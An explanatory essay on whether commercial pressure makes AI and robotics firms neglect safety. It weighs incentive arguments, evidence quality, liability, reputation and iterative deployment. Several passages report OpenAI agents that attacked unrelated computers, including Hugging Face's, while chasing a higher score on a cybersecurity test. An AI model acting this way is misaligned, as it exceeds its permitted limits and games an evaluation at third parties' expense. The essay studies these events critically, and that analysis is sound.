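# Do commercial incentives make ethics an afterthought in AI and robotics? How firms handle safety trade-offs

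## What the question means and what counts as evidence

Companies that build AI systems and robots decide how much testing, review and protective design each product gets before customers use it. These steps take time and money, and firms often decide with a launch date already set and rivals working on similar products. Suppose a company has promised a hospital chain that its robot carts, which carry medicines between wards, will arrive on 1 October. In mid-September, test engineers find that the carts sometimes fail to stop for a person who steps out from behind a door. The engineers ask for two more weeks, but the sales director points out that the contract sets the delivery date. This is a safety trade-off, a decision in which a safeguard (a test, limit, review, design feature or delay meant to prevent harm) takes time or money, reduces performance or loses the firm customers.

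Critics say that firms routinely decide against the safeguard in such cases, and that ethics is an afterthought. Kate Darling, who leads research on robotics, ethics and society at the Robotics and AI Institute, made a version of this charge at a conference in March 2026. As quoted in Nextgov's *Robotics ethicist calls for stronger US guardrails as automation accelerates*, Darling said that companies are rewarded for profit and for being first to market, and that they follow their ethics boards only when the advice does not conflict with profit. Darling also wanted engineering teams to include social scientists from the start, so that ethics is not added at the end.

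### Three readings of "afterthought"

Darling makes a claim about timing and a claim about who wins a conflict. The word "afterthought" can also refer to a lack of resources. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

The timing claim is that firms consider safety late, once the design is fixed and the release date is public. Dated records can test this by showing when the first safety review took place and what the firm could still change by then. The hospital engineers found their fault two weeks before delivery. If they had tested the carts around doorways in the spring, the fix might have cost very little.

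The resources claim is that safety gets few people, few hours and little equipment. The evidence is headcounts, budgets and weeks of testing, but there is no agreed standard for how much is enough. Three testers may be plenty for a robot vacuum cleaner and far too few for a machine that lifts patients. A cut over time, or a promised budget that never arrived, is easier to interpret than the level of resources at a single point in time.

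The conflict claim is that firms choose revenue over safety when the two conflict. Testing it requires a case in which someone proposed a safeguard, someone knew what it would cost, and the firm decided whether to adopt it. This is the most serious of the charges and the hardest to document, because records of both the proposal and its cost have to survive.

How early a company considers safety doesn't always show how much safety affects its decisions. One company may consult its safety staff early and pay them well, then overrule them on launch day, while another may call off a launch because of a single hurried review in the final week.

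### Incentives, externalities and the cost of waiting

A commercial incentive is anything that makes a choice financially rewarding for a firm or its managers. A sales director whose bonus depends on delivery in October has one, even though the bonus is trivial to the company. Sales, market share, investment and the share price also create commercial incentives, and the sums can be very large. Training a leading general-purpose AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that pace the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. In robotics, investors valued Figure AI, a maker of humanoid robots, at $39 billion in 2025, fifteen times its value in early 2024, according to *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025).

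The opportunity cost of safety is the output or sales a firm gives up when it spends time and staff on safeguards. If the robot company sells 40 carts a week at a margin of $5,000 each, a fortnight's delay holds up $400,000 in margin. The true cost is smaller if the hospitals wait and larger if they buy from a rival. Racing means speeding up development or release for fear that a competitor might get there first. Bengio and colleagues describe the same pressure on AI developers, who risk losing market share to less cautious firms when they hold a model back for more tests.

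An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the firm does not count it. If the cart knocks down a visitor, for example, the injury falls on someone who had no part in the sale. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI systems that people use to make intimate images of others without consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that the product's price does not reflect.

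Suppose the two weeks of testing cost the firm $400,000 and cut the chance of a serious accident by 2 percentage points, and that such an accident would do $30 million of harm in total. The testing then prevents $600,000 of expected harm, which is more than it costs, so it is worth doing for everyone taken together. But if the firm expects to bear only a third of the harm, through damages and lost business, its own expected saving is $200,000, and a firm that looks only at profit ships on 1 October without the testing. Liability, reputation and regulation matter so much to the argument because they can raise the share of the harm that the firm bears.

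Companies' regulatory filings are one way to check whether they count harms to outsiders. Firms registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, must disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would think important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 AI incidents and found 1,901 for which they could compare the company's filings before and after. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk, before or after the event, for 67% of system failures, such as false output or security holes, and for 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation or damage to independent news outlets. A general warning of the right type was enough for a match, which favours the companies. However, the researchers could see what firms disclosed but not what the incidents cost them, so some of the undisclosed harms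 may have been expensive for the companies.

### Safety is narrower than ethics

Safety, in engineering, means preventing injury and accidents. Ethics includes safety but also covers fairness, privacy, consent and military use. A robotic hospital cart might never hit a patient but still film patients in bed without their consent. Another manufacturer might refuse army contracts and check its software for bias, yet sell a machine with faulty brakes. An ethics review is a company procedure in which staff or outsiders judge a product's effects on people and can ask for changes.

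The meanings of "safety" and "ethics" are further apart in AI research. "Safety" often means keeping very capable systems under human control and covers risks as severe as human extinction, while "ethics" concerns bias, accountability and harms already under way. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, classified 6,442 conference papers as safety or ethics and found that 83% of collaborations were within one field. In the papers that *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) surveys, research on the management of workers by algorithms falls almost entirely under ethics, and most research on the inner mechanisms of models falls under safety.

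Company policies show the same division. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, publish safety frameworks that set out the safeguards they will have in place before they train or release more capable models. Bengio and colleagues list twelve such frameworks. Most focus on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems, and only Nvidia's and Cohere's name discrimination as a risk. A company could therefore comply fully with most of these frameworks and still sell a biased hiring tool.

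Companies do sometimes disclose the risk of ethical harms, though. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had failed to disclose the risk type for 85% of incidents of demeaning or discriminatory output before 2024, but for only 3% since. Their explanation is that people who suffer discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain, sue or leave, whereas harm to the public at large rarely gives any one person a claim. For those society-wide harms, the undisclosed share fell only from 99% to 96%.

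### Four questions for any case

To distinguish a real sacrifice of safety from an ordinary accident, we ask whether the firm knew of the risk, whether a safeguard was available, whether the firm dropped or delayed it, and whether a commercial reason is on record.

Knowledge means that someone with authority at the firm knew of the risk before the harm occurred. A warning to the person who sets the launch date is stronger evidence of this than a note in a tester's files. Because almost every fix looks easy in hindsight, availability means that the safeguard existed at the time, at a price and on a schedule the firm could have managed.

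Most cases offer weak evidence that a firm acted for commercial reasons. The fact that a firm made money and somebody got hurt does not establish why the firm acted as it did. Engineers also leave out safeguards because they judge a risk to be small, or because the safeguard creates hazards of its own. For example, a cart that stops at every shadow delivers medicines late. Establishing a commercial motive therefore requires a document, a statement from someone who took part, or an official finding. Cases in which a firm kept a safeguard and paid for it also belong in the record, as evidence that commercial incentives do not always make ethics an afterthought.

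If the answer to all four questions is yes, there is a strong case that the firm put revenue ahead of safety. If the firm knew of the risk and had a remedy, but there is no evidence of a commercial reason for its decision, the case may show bad judgement and is weak evidence about the effect of commercial incentives.

### Kinds of evidence, strongest first

A finding is something a court, regulator or investigation has established, while an allegation is what a party claims. Most of what the public knows about decisions inside AI and robotics firms is still allegation or the company's own account, so the kind of source behind a claim matters a good deal. The sources, roughly from strongest to weakest, are official investigations, internal documents, a company's own post-mortem, complaints filed in court, resignation essays and press reports.

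Official investigators can demand records and examine wreckage, and they have no product to defend, but their remit is often narrower than readers assume. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents, including some crashes of self-driving cars. Under *49 C.F.R. § 831.4*, its investigations are fact-finding proceedings that do not aim to determine liability or blame. Federal law also keeps the board's reports out of damages suits; Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a judge applying the ban. A lawyer writing in *The Impact of NTSB Reports in Civil Litigation*, published by the American pilots' association AOPA, notes that litigators usually have more time and money for a single crash than the board does. An NTSB report is therefore excellent evidence of what happened, but often weak evidence of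 why a manager chose the cheaper option.

Internal documents can be better evidence of motive, because people wrote them for colleagues before they knew how things would end. They can also mislead badly when taken out of context. The most famous example is the "Pinto memo". Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford had waited eight years to make its Pinto car safer in collisions because an internal cost-benefit analysis, with a dollar value on human life, had shown that the changes were not worth the cost. Ford did prepare such an analysis, but in 1973, when the Pinto had been in production for three years, so it cannot have been the reason for the car's design. Ford used it to support its objections to a proposed federal rule. It dealt with fires after rollovers, not the rear-end collisions at issue in the scandal, and it covered 12.5 million vehicles from every manufacturer.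 It compared $137 million for modifications, at $11 per vehicle, with $49.5 million in benefits to society, using the regulator's own figure for the value of a life. The regulator did decide in 1978 that the Pinto's fuel tank was defective, so the magazine had grounds for alarm about the car even though it misread the document.

A company's own post-mortem, such as the one OpenAI published after withdrawing its April 2025 GPT-4o update, draws on knowledge that no outsider has, but the company chooses what to include. Admissions against its own interest deserve weight, though a post-mortem that doesn't mention revenue isn't evidence for or against a commercial motive. Such accounts are rare. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, under 2%. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), most of what anyone knows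 about the practices of leading AI developers comes from information the developers deliberately released.

Complaints in lawsuits give specific names and dates, and fabrication in them carries a penalty. But most complaints in US federal courts need only a lawyer's signature, and even a sworn complaint tells one side, with facts chosen to fit a legal claim. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, alleges the company fired him for warning about its robots, while the company says it fired him for poor performance and calls his allegations false. Both accounts are claims until a court rules on them.

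Resignation essays come from insiders, some of whom gave up a good deal of money to write them. But nobody cross-examines the writers, who may have seen only part of the company, hold a grievance, or be bound by a confidentiality agreement that keeps out the most telling details. The California report adds another reason for vagueness. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law, and legal protection for staff who speak up often depends on a breach of law.

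Press reports come last because their quality varies so much. A story based on leaked emails is nearly as reliable as the emails, while one based on a single unnamed source is about as reliable as that person's memory. *Pinto Madness* put the deaths from Pinto fires at 500 or more. The regulator's investigation found 27 deaths in rear-end crashes with fire up to mid-1977, and did not establish how many of the victims would have survived without the fire.

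### Why a list of scandals cannot give a rate

Even perfect evidence about every known case would not show how often firms sacrifice safety, because the public learns about failures but mostly not about caution or shortcuts that happened to hurt nobody.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the route into a public incident database as a funnel. Someone must detect the harm, recognise an AI system as the source and record it. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must capture the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If each of these six steps let through 70% of the harms that reached it, about 12% would enter the database. Some harms are also more likely to be recorded than others. A chatbot response that shocks an American user and goes viral is easily recorded,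 but a credit-scoring model that marks down certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably never appears. Slow harms are also likely to be missed. According to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, growing emotional dependence on a chatbot seldom produces a single reportable event.

The number of reported harms depends on how readily people report harm, how widely they use the systems, and how often each use does harm. A rising count may mean only that more people use AI.

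Most decisions about trade-offs inside firms also leave no public trace, so counting scandals can give a misleading picture of how often firms cut corners. Suppose two industries each face 1,000 safety trade-offs. In the first, firms take the shortcut 100 times, and one shortcut in ten injures somebody and causes a scandal. In the second, they take it 500 times, and one in fifty does. Both industries produce ten scandals, although firms in the second cut corners five times as often. Scandals can also overstate the problem, because careful firms have accidents too, and newspapers may report those as greed.

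Statisticians can put limits on how much unseen cases could change the answer, but the limits are wide. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends that incident databases use a method from the economist Charles Manski, which calculates the result if the unseen cases all went one way and then if they all went the other. If 10 of 100 known decisions were shortcuts and outsiders haven't seen another 900, the true rate of shortcuts is between 1% and 91%. Only better records narrow the range. Aviation crews can report near misses through a confidential system, but the equivalents for AI in healthcare and content moderation are much less standardised.

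A scandal can be a poor guide to a product's accident rate, as the Ford Pinto shows. According to trial evidence cited in *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), the car had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year for every million on the road, against 7.3 for small cars in general and 6.8 for all vehicles. For fires after rear-end collisions, the hazard that made the Pinto notorious, a later Ford analysis put its fatality rate about 22% above that of comparable cars, though the comparison group included the Volkswagen Beetle, which has no fuel tank at the back.

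## The view that commercial pressure pushes safety aside

People who think firms routinely cut corners on safety rely mostly on an argument about incentives, because a count of scandals can't show how often it happens. Many of a product's harms fall on people who never bought it. A safeguard costs money now, but its benefit is an accident that doesn't happen, so nobody can point to it afterwards. The managers who decide earn bonuses and promotions for launches and growth, and if they wait, rivals take their customers. So when a safeguard conflicts with revenue, firms usually choose revenue, even if their employees want to do the right thing.

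The robot company with the hospital contract shows how these premises fit together. It expects to bear only a third of the harm that two more weeks of testing would prevent. Suppose a safeguard costs C and cuts the chance of an accident by p, the accident would do harm H, and the firm would bear a share s of that harm. The firm profits from the safeguard only if C is less than s × p × H, while people as a whole gain whenever C is less than p × H. For the robot company, these limits are $200,000 and $600,000, so any safeguard that costs an amount between them, such as the $400,000 of testing, loses the company money even though people as a whole would gain.

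The other premises widen the gap. A manager who expects to change jobs before any accident happens gives the $200,000 little weight. A rival who could take over the contract raises C for the company, even though the hospitals lose almost nothing if the rival's carts are just as good. But the argument applies only to safeguards that are expensive compared with what the firm stands to lose. The company would gain by adopting a $50,000 fix that prevents the same harm, so the view doesn't imply that firms neglect every safeguard.

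### Harm to outsiders

Bengio and colleagues list this problem among the market failures that make AI risks hard to manage. They write that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 who was most exposed to AI risks and who should deal with them. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds, and could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. They judged users and the general public the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues conclude that incentives are misaligned, but note that this split between those at risk and those responsible is common elsewhere, since the public usually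 depends on engineers and officials to uphold standards.

The premise therefore requires victims who are outsiders and who can't make the firm pay. The OpenAI paper *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault, which could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers. A pedestrian with a broken leg knows which car did it and can sue, but a voter who read AI-generated disinformation for a month before an election can't easily name a defendant or put a figure on the loss.

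Blame can also fall on the wrong person. According to Nextgov, Kate Darling said that the human operator often takes the blame when something goes wrong with a machine, even if design or management decisions led to the failure. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When the operator takes the blame, the firm bears a smaller share of the harm than the law might suggest.

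Firms can escape some of the consequences of an unsafe product even when it harms their own customers. In principle, customers who know that a product is risky will pay less for it or buy something else, but they won't pay extra for safety they can't recognize. Askell and colleagues point out that consumers can't judge the safety of aviation software for themselves, and that complex machine learning models are at least as hard to judge.

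### Paying now to prevent an accident later

According to the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), economic theory suggests that firms invest too little in reducing risk when the cost is immediate and the benefit is delayed and uncertain, though evidence is scarce. Askell and colleagues write that careful developers spend money on curating data, testing systems and studying their social impact, and may also have to accept worse performance, as when a maker limits the speed of a self-driving car. Some give up a product's revenue altogether by refusing to build it, as with a facial recognition system that could undermine civil liberties.

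Commercial pressure can push safety aside partly because firms rarely find out whether their safety spending did any good. Upfront cost and uncertain benefit don't fully explain the problem, since firms often spend money before they know the return. AI developers, for example, pay to train a model before they know how well it will sell. If two weeks of testing cut the chance of a serious accident by 2 percentage points, the outcome is the same with or without the test in 98 cases out of 100. A manager who skips the test will usually see nothing go wrong and may conclude that the engineers were too cautious.

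The premise is weaker for faults that show up quickly. A robot that drops one parcel in twenty annoys customers within a day, which gives its maker a clear commercial reason to fix it. The argument is strongest for rare, severe accidents and for slow harms that nobody connects to the product.

### Managers and rivals

The claim about managers rests more on reasoning than on data about their pay. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an analysis of insurance for frontier AI firms, managers probably have incentives to favour short-term revenue growth over long-term safety, and start-ups face pressure both to survive and to dominate the market. These incentives would push safeguards aside only if managers gained more from a launch than they lost from a later accident. Bonuses tied to launches would have that effect. Large shareholdings have the opposite effect, because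 a founder whose wealth is in the company's shares loses a lot if a scandal ruins it. But shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so this incentive stops growing once the possible harm exceeds the value of the firm.

The kind of revenue matters too. Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned in February 2026, objected to the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* quotes her argument that advertising could give OpenAI a reason to influence users in ways nobody has the tools to understand. A company that earns more when people spend longer with its chatbot has a reason to keep them talking, which is worse for their wellbeing than charging a one-off fee.

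The claim about rivals has more theory behind it. According to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, firms in very competitive markets tend to underinvest in safety when fixed costs are high, each extra customer costs little to serve, and a product becomes more useful as more people use it. This roughly describes AI, since training a model is expensive and serving each extra user is cheap. However, the report notes a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market.

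Delay hurts a firm most if the customers it loses don't come back. Askell and colleagues give several reasons they might not, including patents, the cost of switching, and the leader's early access to scarce chips, data and researchers. They also say that being first may bring no advantage, because later entrants can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for regulation to settle. Some researchers argue that these benefits often outweigh those of going first. Askell and colleagues therefore describe their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, in which going first brings at least a moderate advantage.

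Formal models of racing give different results on how competition affects caution. In Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), for example, competition generally makes firms that build products on another company's AI model spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the company that supplies the model may spend too little.

Companies may hurry because they believe going first brings an advantage, even if the advantage is small. In July 2026, leading AI researchers and executives said in a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that companies are under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. According to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies have signed it. The signatures are good evidence of what people inside these companies believe about their rivals, and a company that acts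 on this belief will hurry even if the belief is wrong.

### Good people, bad incentives

The structural version of the view blames incentives rather than people's character. Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, is one of its early proponents in robotics. In Robohub's *Robotics needs to get political* (2015), he described most roboticists as people of high ideals who would be horrified if their machines served only to enrich the very rich. He nevertheless argued that "ethics need teeth", meaning that principles should lead to standards and then to legislation. At the time, he was helping to write a British standard whose draft covered 15 ethical hazards of robots. His main concern was who would benefit from robots, so his argument supports common rules more than any particular claim about accidents.

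Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, goes further when speaking for himself. At a summit in Copenhagen in 2026, he said of AI companies that "even when they're led by people with goodwill, it's a question of survival", according to CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*. He argued that a company that doesn't do what the others do will disappear, and that the solution is for democracies to make rules that apply to all of them.

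In October 2026, Bengio asked researchers who put safety first to quit frontier AI companies. In his open letter in the newsletter Transformer, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he wrote that chief executives face real constraints from shareholders, profit and the race they think they are in, and that safety work at the companies sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. But he also blamed the executives for speaking often about the danger without doing enough about it.

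The letter raises a problem for the structural version of this view. If competition forces every company to hurry, one researcher's departure changes little, because the company can hire a replacement. Bengio acknowledges that staff who stay have far more information and resources than the public. He replies that they could work at organisations with no shareholders, such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded, to which Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million that month. The letter is therefore partly a recruitment appeal. Departures would matter much more if enough people left to slow all the companies down.

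Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In his resignation post, quoted by Financial Express, he wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in how much was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

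That motive isn't purely commercial. People who think their rivals are reckless may hurry even if they don't care about money, and a non-profit could do the same. Coxon's account is therefore strong evidence of racing but weaker evidence that profit drives it. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team at about the same time, similarly wrote that companies were racing while "underinvesting in safety", according to *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026). These accounts come from people who were unhappy enough to leave, and staff who think their employer gets the balance right rarely publish essays saying so.

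### Robinson's argument about culture

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026, attributes the problem to the company's habits. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In October he published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". The essay criticizes iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. Robinson argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*.

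Robinson wants AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, and he didn't think better rules would be enough. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes him as writing, "We need to talk about culture". OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

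If Robinson is right, a company with no rivals could still launch too early, because its leaders would assume they could fix whatever went wrong. Rules that slow every company equally would then leave part of the problem unsolved. His account fits the idea that safety is an afterthought because it comes late better than it fits the charge that managers knowingly choose revenue over safety.

Culture and incentives are hard to separate, though. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes Robinson as writing that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". If so, the market has rewarded the habits he criticises, and a slower company might never have grown large enough to attract such criticism. Nuclear power and aviation don't settle the matter, because both combine cautious habits with strict regulation. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee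 says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that both industries also learned much of their caution from disasters that killed thousands of people. Robinson replies that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do far more harm than any meltdown, so AI companies can't safely learn the same way.

### Ethics washing

The harshest version of the view is that corporate ethics is mostly public relations, a practice critics call ethics washing. On this account, a company sets up an ethics board, publishes principles or consults philosophers to reassure customers and regulators, then makes the same decisions it would have made anyway.

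Darling's remark that firms follow their ethics boards only when the advice doesn't conflict with profit is milder than the claim that these boards change nothing of substance or exist for publicity. If Darling is right, a board can still get a biased data set replaced or a misleading label corrected. A board's purpose is difficult to prove, because a company that sincerely wants advice and one that wants publicity may set up the same committee.

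Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on New York Magazine's interviews with former AI company staff, says that Anthropic invited religious thinkers to discuss the morality of its models but wouldn't explain how their views affected its decisions. One of them wondered whether the company wanted them as a religious endorsement. This second-hand account of one person's doubt shows that the advisers had no visible power, but not that Anthropic ignored them. Scripps News reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic until February 2026, wrote on resigning that it was hard to make sure that an organisation's values really guide its actions. That can be hard even when people hold those values sincerely.

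Better evidence would be a record of what the company did with advice that was expensive to follow, or of what happens to staff who recommend delay.

The ethics-washing claim is also in some tension with the rest of the argument. A company pays for a reputation for ethics only if the reputation is worth money, but then a scandal would cost it money too, which is a commercial reason to be careful. Both claims can be true if the public can see a company's principles but not its decisions. The company can then benefit from looking careful without paying to be careful, until an accident or a leaked document exposes it.

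### The weakest premise

The premise most open to attack is that firms escape the consequences of the harm they do. Injured people sue, customers leave and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues accept that these pressures give companies reasons to be careful, especially companies that expect to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, pointed to civil and criminal liability when he rejected a proposal to slow AI development in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia sells chips used to train AI models, so Huang had a commercial reason to oppose a slowdown, but the liability law he referred to does exist.

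How much legal liability costs AI companies in practice is less clear. Bengio and colleagues write that tort, criminal and contract law already apply to these companies, but that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice. A model's developer, the firm that builds an application on it, the business that deploys the application and the person who uses it may all share responsibility. Much of the information about how the developer managed the risk isn't public.

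According to *Both eyes open* (2023), which models the regulation of AI companies, a serious accident at one firm could also hurt the others by provoking a government backlash and a collapse in funding for the whole industry. Every company therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but a weaker reason to be careful itself, because its competitors would bear some of the damage from its own accident.

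Either the critics or their opponents could be right about a firm that pays for only part of the harm it causes, depending on how large that part is. The robot company would lose money on the two weeks of testing if it expected to pay for half of the harm, but would profit if it expected to pay for more than two-thirds.

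## The views that safety pays and that rules, not profit, decide

The robot company's decision about testing depended on how much of the harm it expected to pay for. People who think safety pays believe that customers and courts usually make firms pay for enough of the harm that caution is profitable. Others think the profit motive alone doesn't determine how careful a firm is. In their view, liability law, regulation, rivals and owners determine whether caution makes or loses money, so the same firm can be careful in one setting and careless in another.

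### Reputation and repeat customers

The standard argument that markets reward quality comes from two economics papers. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), by Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler, considers a seller whose customers can judge quality only after buying. The seller can make a quick profit by passing off a cheap product as a good one, but customers who discover the trick stop buying. It stays honest if the future profit it would lose is worth more than the quick gain. The price must therefore be above cost, because a seller that only breaks even has no future profit to lose. Carl Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) treats the higher price as the return on an investment. A new firm sells good products at a loss until customers trust it, then recovers the loss by charging more.

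Suppose the robot company could save k a year by leaving out a sensor, and its reputation for safety brings in extra profit of m a year. If it leaves the sensor out, customers have a chance q of finding out each year, after which the company loses both the saving and the extra profit for good. At an interest rate r, a steady income of m a year is worth m/r today. An income of m + k a year that has a chance q of ending each year is worth (m + k)/(r + q), because the risk of losing it works like a higher interest rate. Keeping the sensor therefore pays if m is at least r × k / q. If the saving is $1 million a year and the interest rate is 10%, a reputation worth $100,000 a year is enough to justify keeping the sensor when customers are certain to find out within the year. If the chance is 2% a year, the reputation has to be worth $5 million a year.

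The argument that safety pays is therefore strongest where customers notice faults quickly. A hospital chain buys carts year after year, records collisions and can compare suppliers, so it is much more likely than a household to spot a bad product. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar case for AI in September 2026. He said that trust and alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) were becoming the qualities that set models apart, and that labs that neglected alignment would fall behind. Thomas (2026), in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*, reports that Zuckerberg also pointed to Meta's delay of its Muse AI agent to strengthen security. That is a company's account of one delay, and the general claim needs evidence that buyers pay more for safer models or stop buying from the makers of unsafe ones.

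The main objection is that reputation encourages safety only if buyers can see how safe a product is, and does little to protect people who aren't buyers. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computers unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, an online hub for open-source AI. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, points out that the victims were third parties, so no customer's choice accounted for the damage.

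Defenders of the reputation argument can reply that customers learn from what happens to strangers. A bank might reasonably worry that an agent that hacks outsiders during a test will also ignore the bank's instructions. Independent auditors can also inform buyers who can't judge safety themselves. But this reply covers only harms that reveal a fault in the product. A customer who asks a model for disinformation and gets it has no reason to complain.

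### Liability and Jensen Huang's answer to a slowdown

People who think safety pays usually rely on liability as well as reputation, because courts can make a firm pay for harm to strangers. Jensen Huang of Nvidia made the case that safety pays in a September 2026 interview with Ezra Klein, a New York Times podcast host. Klein raised the competitive pressure that signatories of the "Pacing the Frontier" statement describe. Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'* that Huang rejected the premise, saying that nobody was pushing AI companies to release untested products and that a company whose product isn't ready shouldn't ship it.

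Huang described the Hugging Face attack as two engineering problems: OpenAI hadn't isolated its agents properly, and it hadn't told them which methods were off limits. If labs couldn't contain their experiments, he said, they should be shut down. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* quotes him calling the labs "companies with agency" and asking officials to apply existing laws. CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast* reports that he also opposed any relief from antitrust or product liability law, but accepted rules for particular products such as self-driving cars.

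Huang's position is strongest on responsibility. A company that blames its rivals for an unsafe launch still chose to launch, and if courts accepted competitive pressure as an excuse, liability would no longer deter unsafe launches. But the signatories were making a claim about cost. A company is free to hold back a product but may lose customers by doing so, and Huang's remark about agency doesn't reduce that loss.

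Liability also comes after the harm. Thomas reports that, weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle US states' lawsuits alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Liability can therefore be expensive, but the states sued long after the products had reached the public. Supporters of Huang's view can reply that a firm expecting such a bill will take care in advance, but this works only if its managers foresee the harm and expect to pay for it.

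Huang told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, while most AI labs put 80% into capability. He expects the labs' balance to flip. However, a chip maker has a strong commercial reason to find faults before shipping, because it can't easily repair a chip that has left the factory. An AI company can change a model on its own servers overnight, which makes it cheaper to release first and fix later. Huang also expects the computing power used for evaluation to grow as much as tenfold, which would be good for Nvidia's sales.

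His proposal to shut down labs that can't contain their tests leaves open who would decide that a lab had failed. Someone would need the authority to inspect labs and close them, which would be far stricter than the rules most of those AI companies now face.

### Early release as a way to learn

Releasing a product early can also make it safer. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defends iterative deployment on the grounds that a company can't discover everything in a laboratory. If it releases weaker systems first, it finds out how people misuse them while the possible harm is still limited, and the public and governments get time to adapt. A company that worked in secret for years would release a much more powerful system without any of that experience. The robot company could similarly run six carts in one hospital, with a member of staff beside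 each, before delivering hundreds.

The defence depends on early failures being small, visible and reversible. David Robinson objects that trial and error guarantees periodic failures. That matters little when a supervised cart scrapes a wall, but far more when a company releases a system to millions of people at once, because it can't supervise each of them.

Another problem is that the agents in the Hugging Face attack did the damage during a test, not after a release. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, and the attack forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Altman later said that companies may have to pace AI development so that society has time to harden against new capabilities. OpenAI had justified releasing systems early with the same concern, that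 society needs time to adapt.

Early release also brings in customers and revenue, so a company that cared only about sales would do it too. To tell the motives apart, we would need to see whether the company narrows or withdraws a release when early users report harm, and how much revenue it gives up by doing so.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's theory is that a careful company can raise the standard for all the others. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that the company wanted AI companies to compete on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, explains how this "race to the top" is supposed to work. Anthropic publishes safety techniques, which other companies can adopt. Its responsible practices also attract researchers, and when one of these practices leads a recruit to accept an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the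 companies they turned down. He writes that other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

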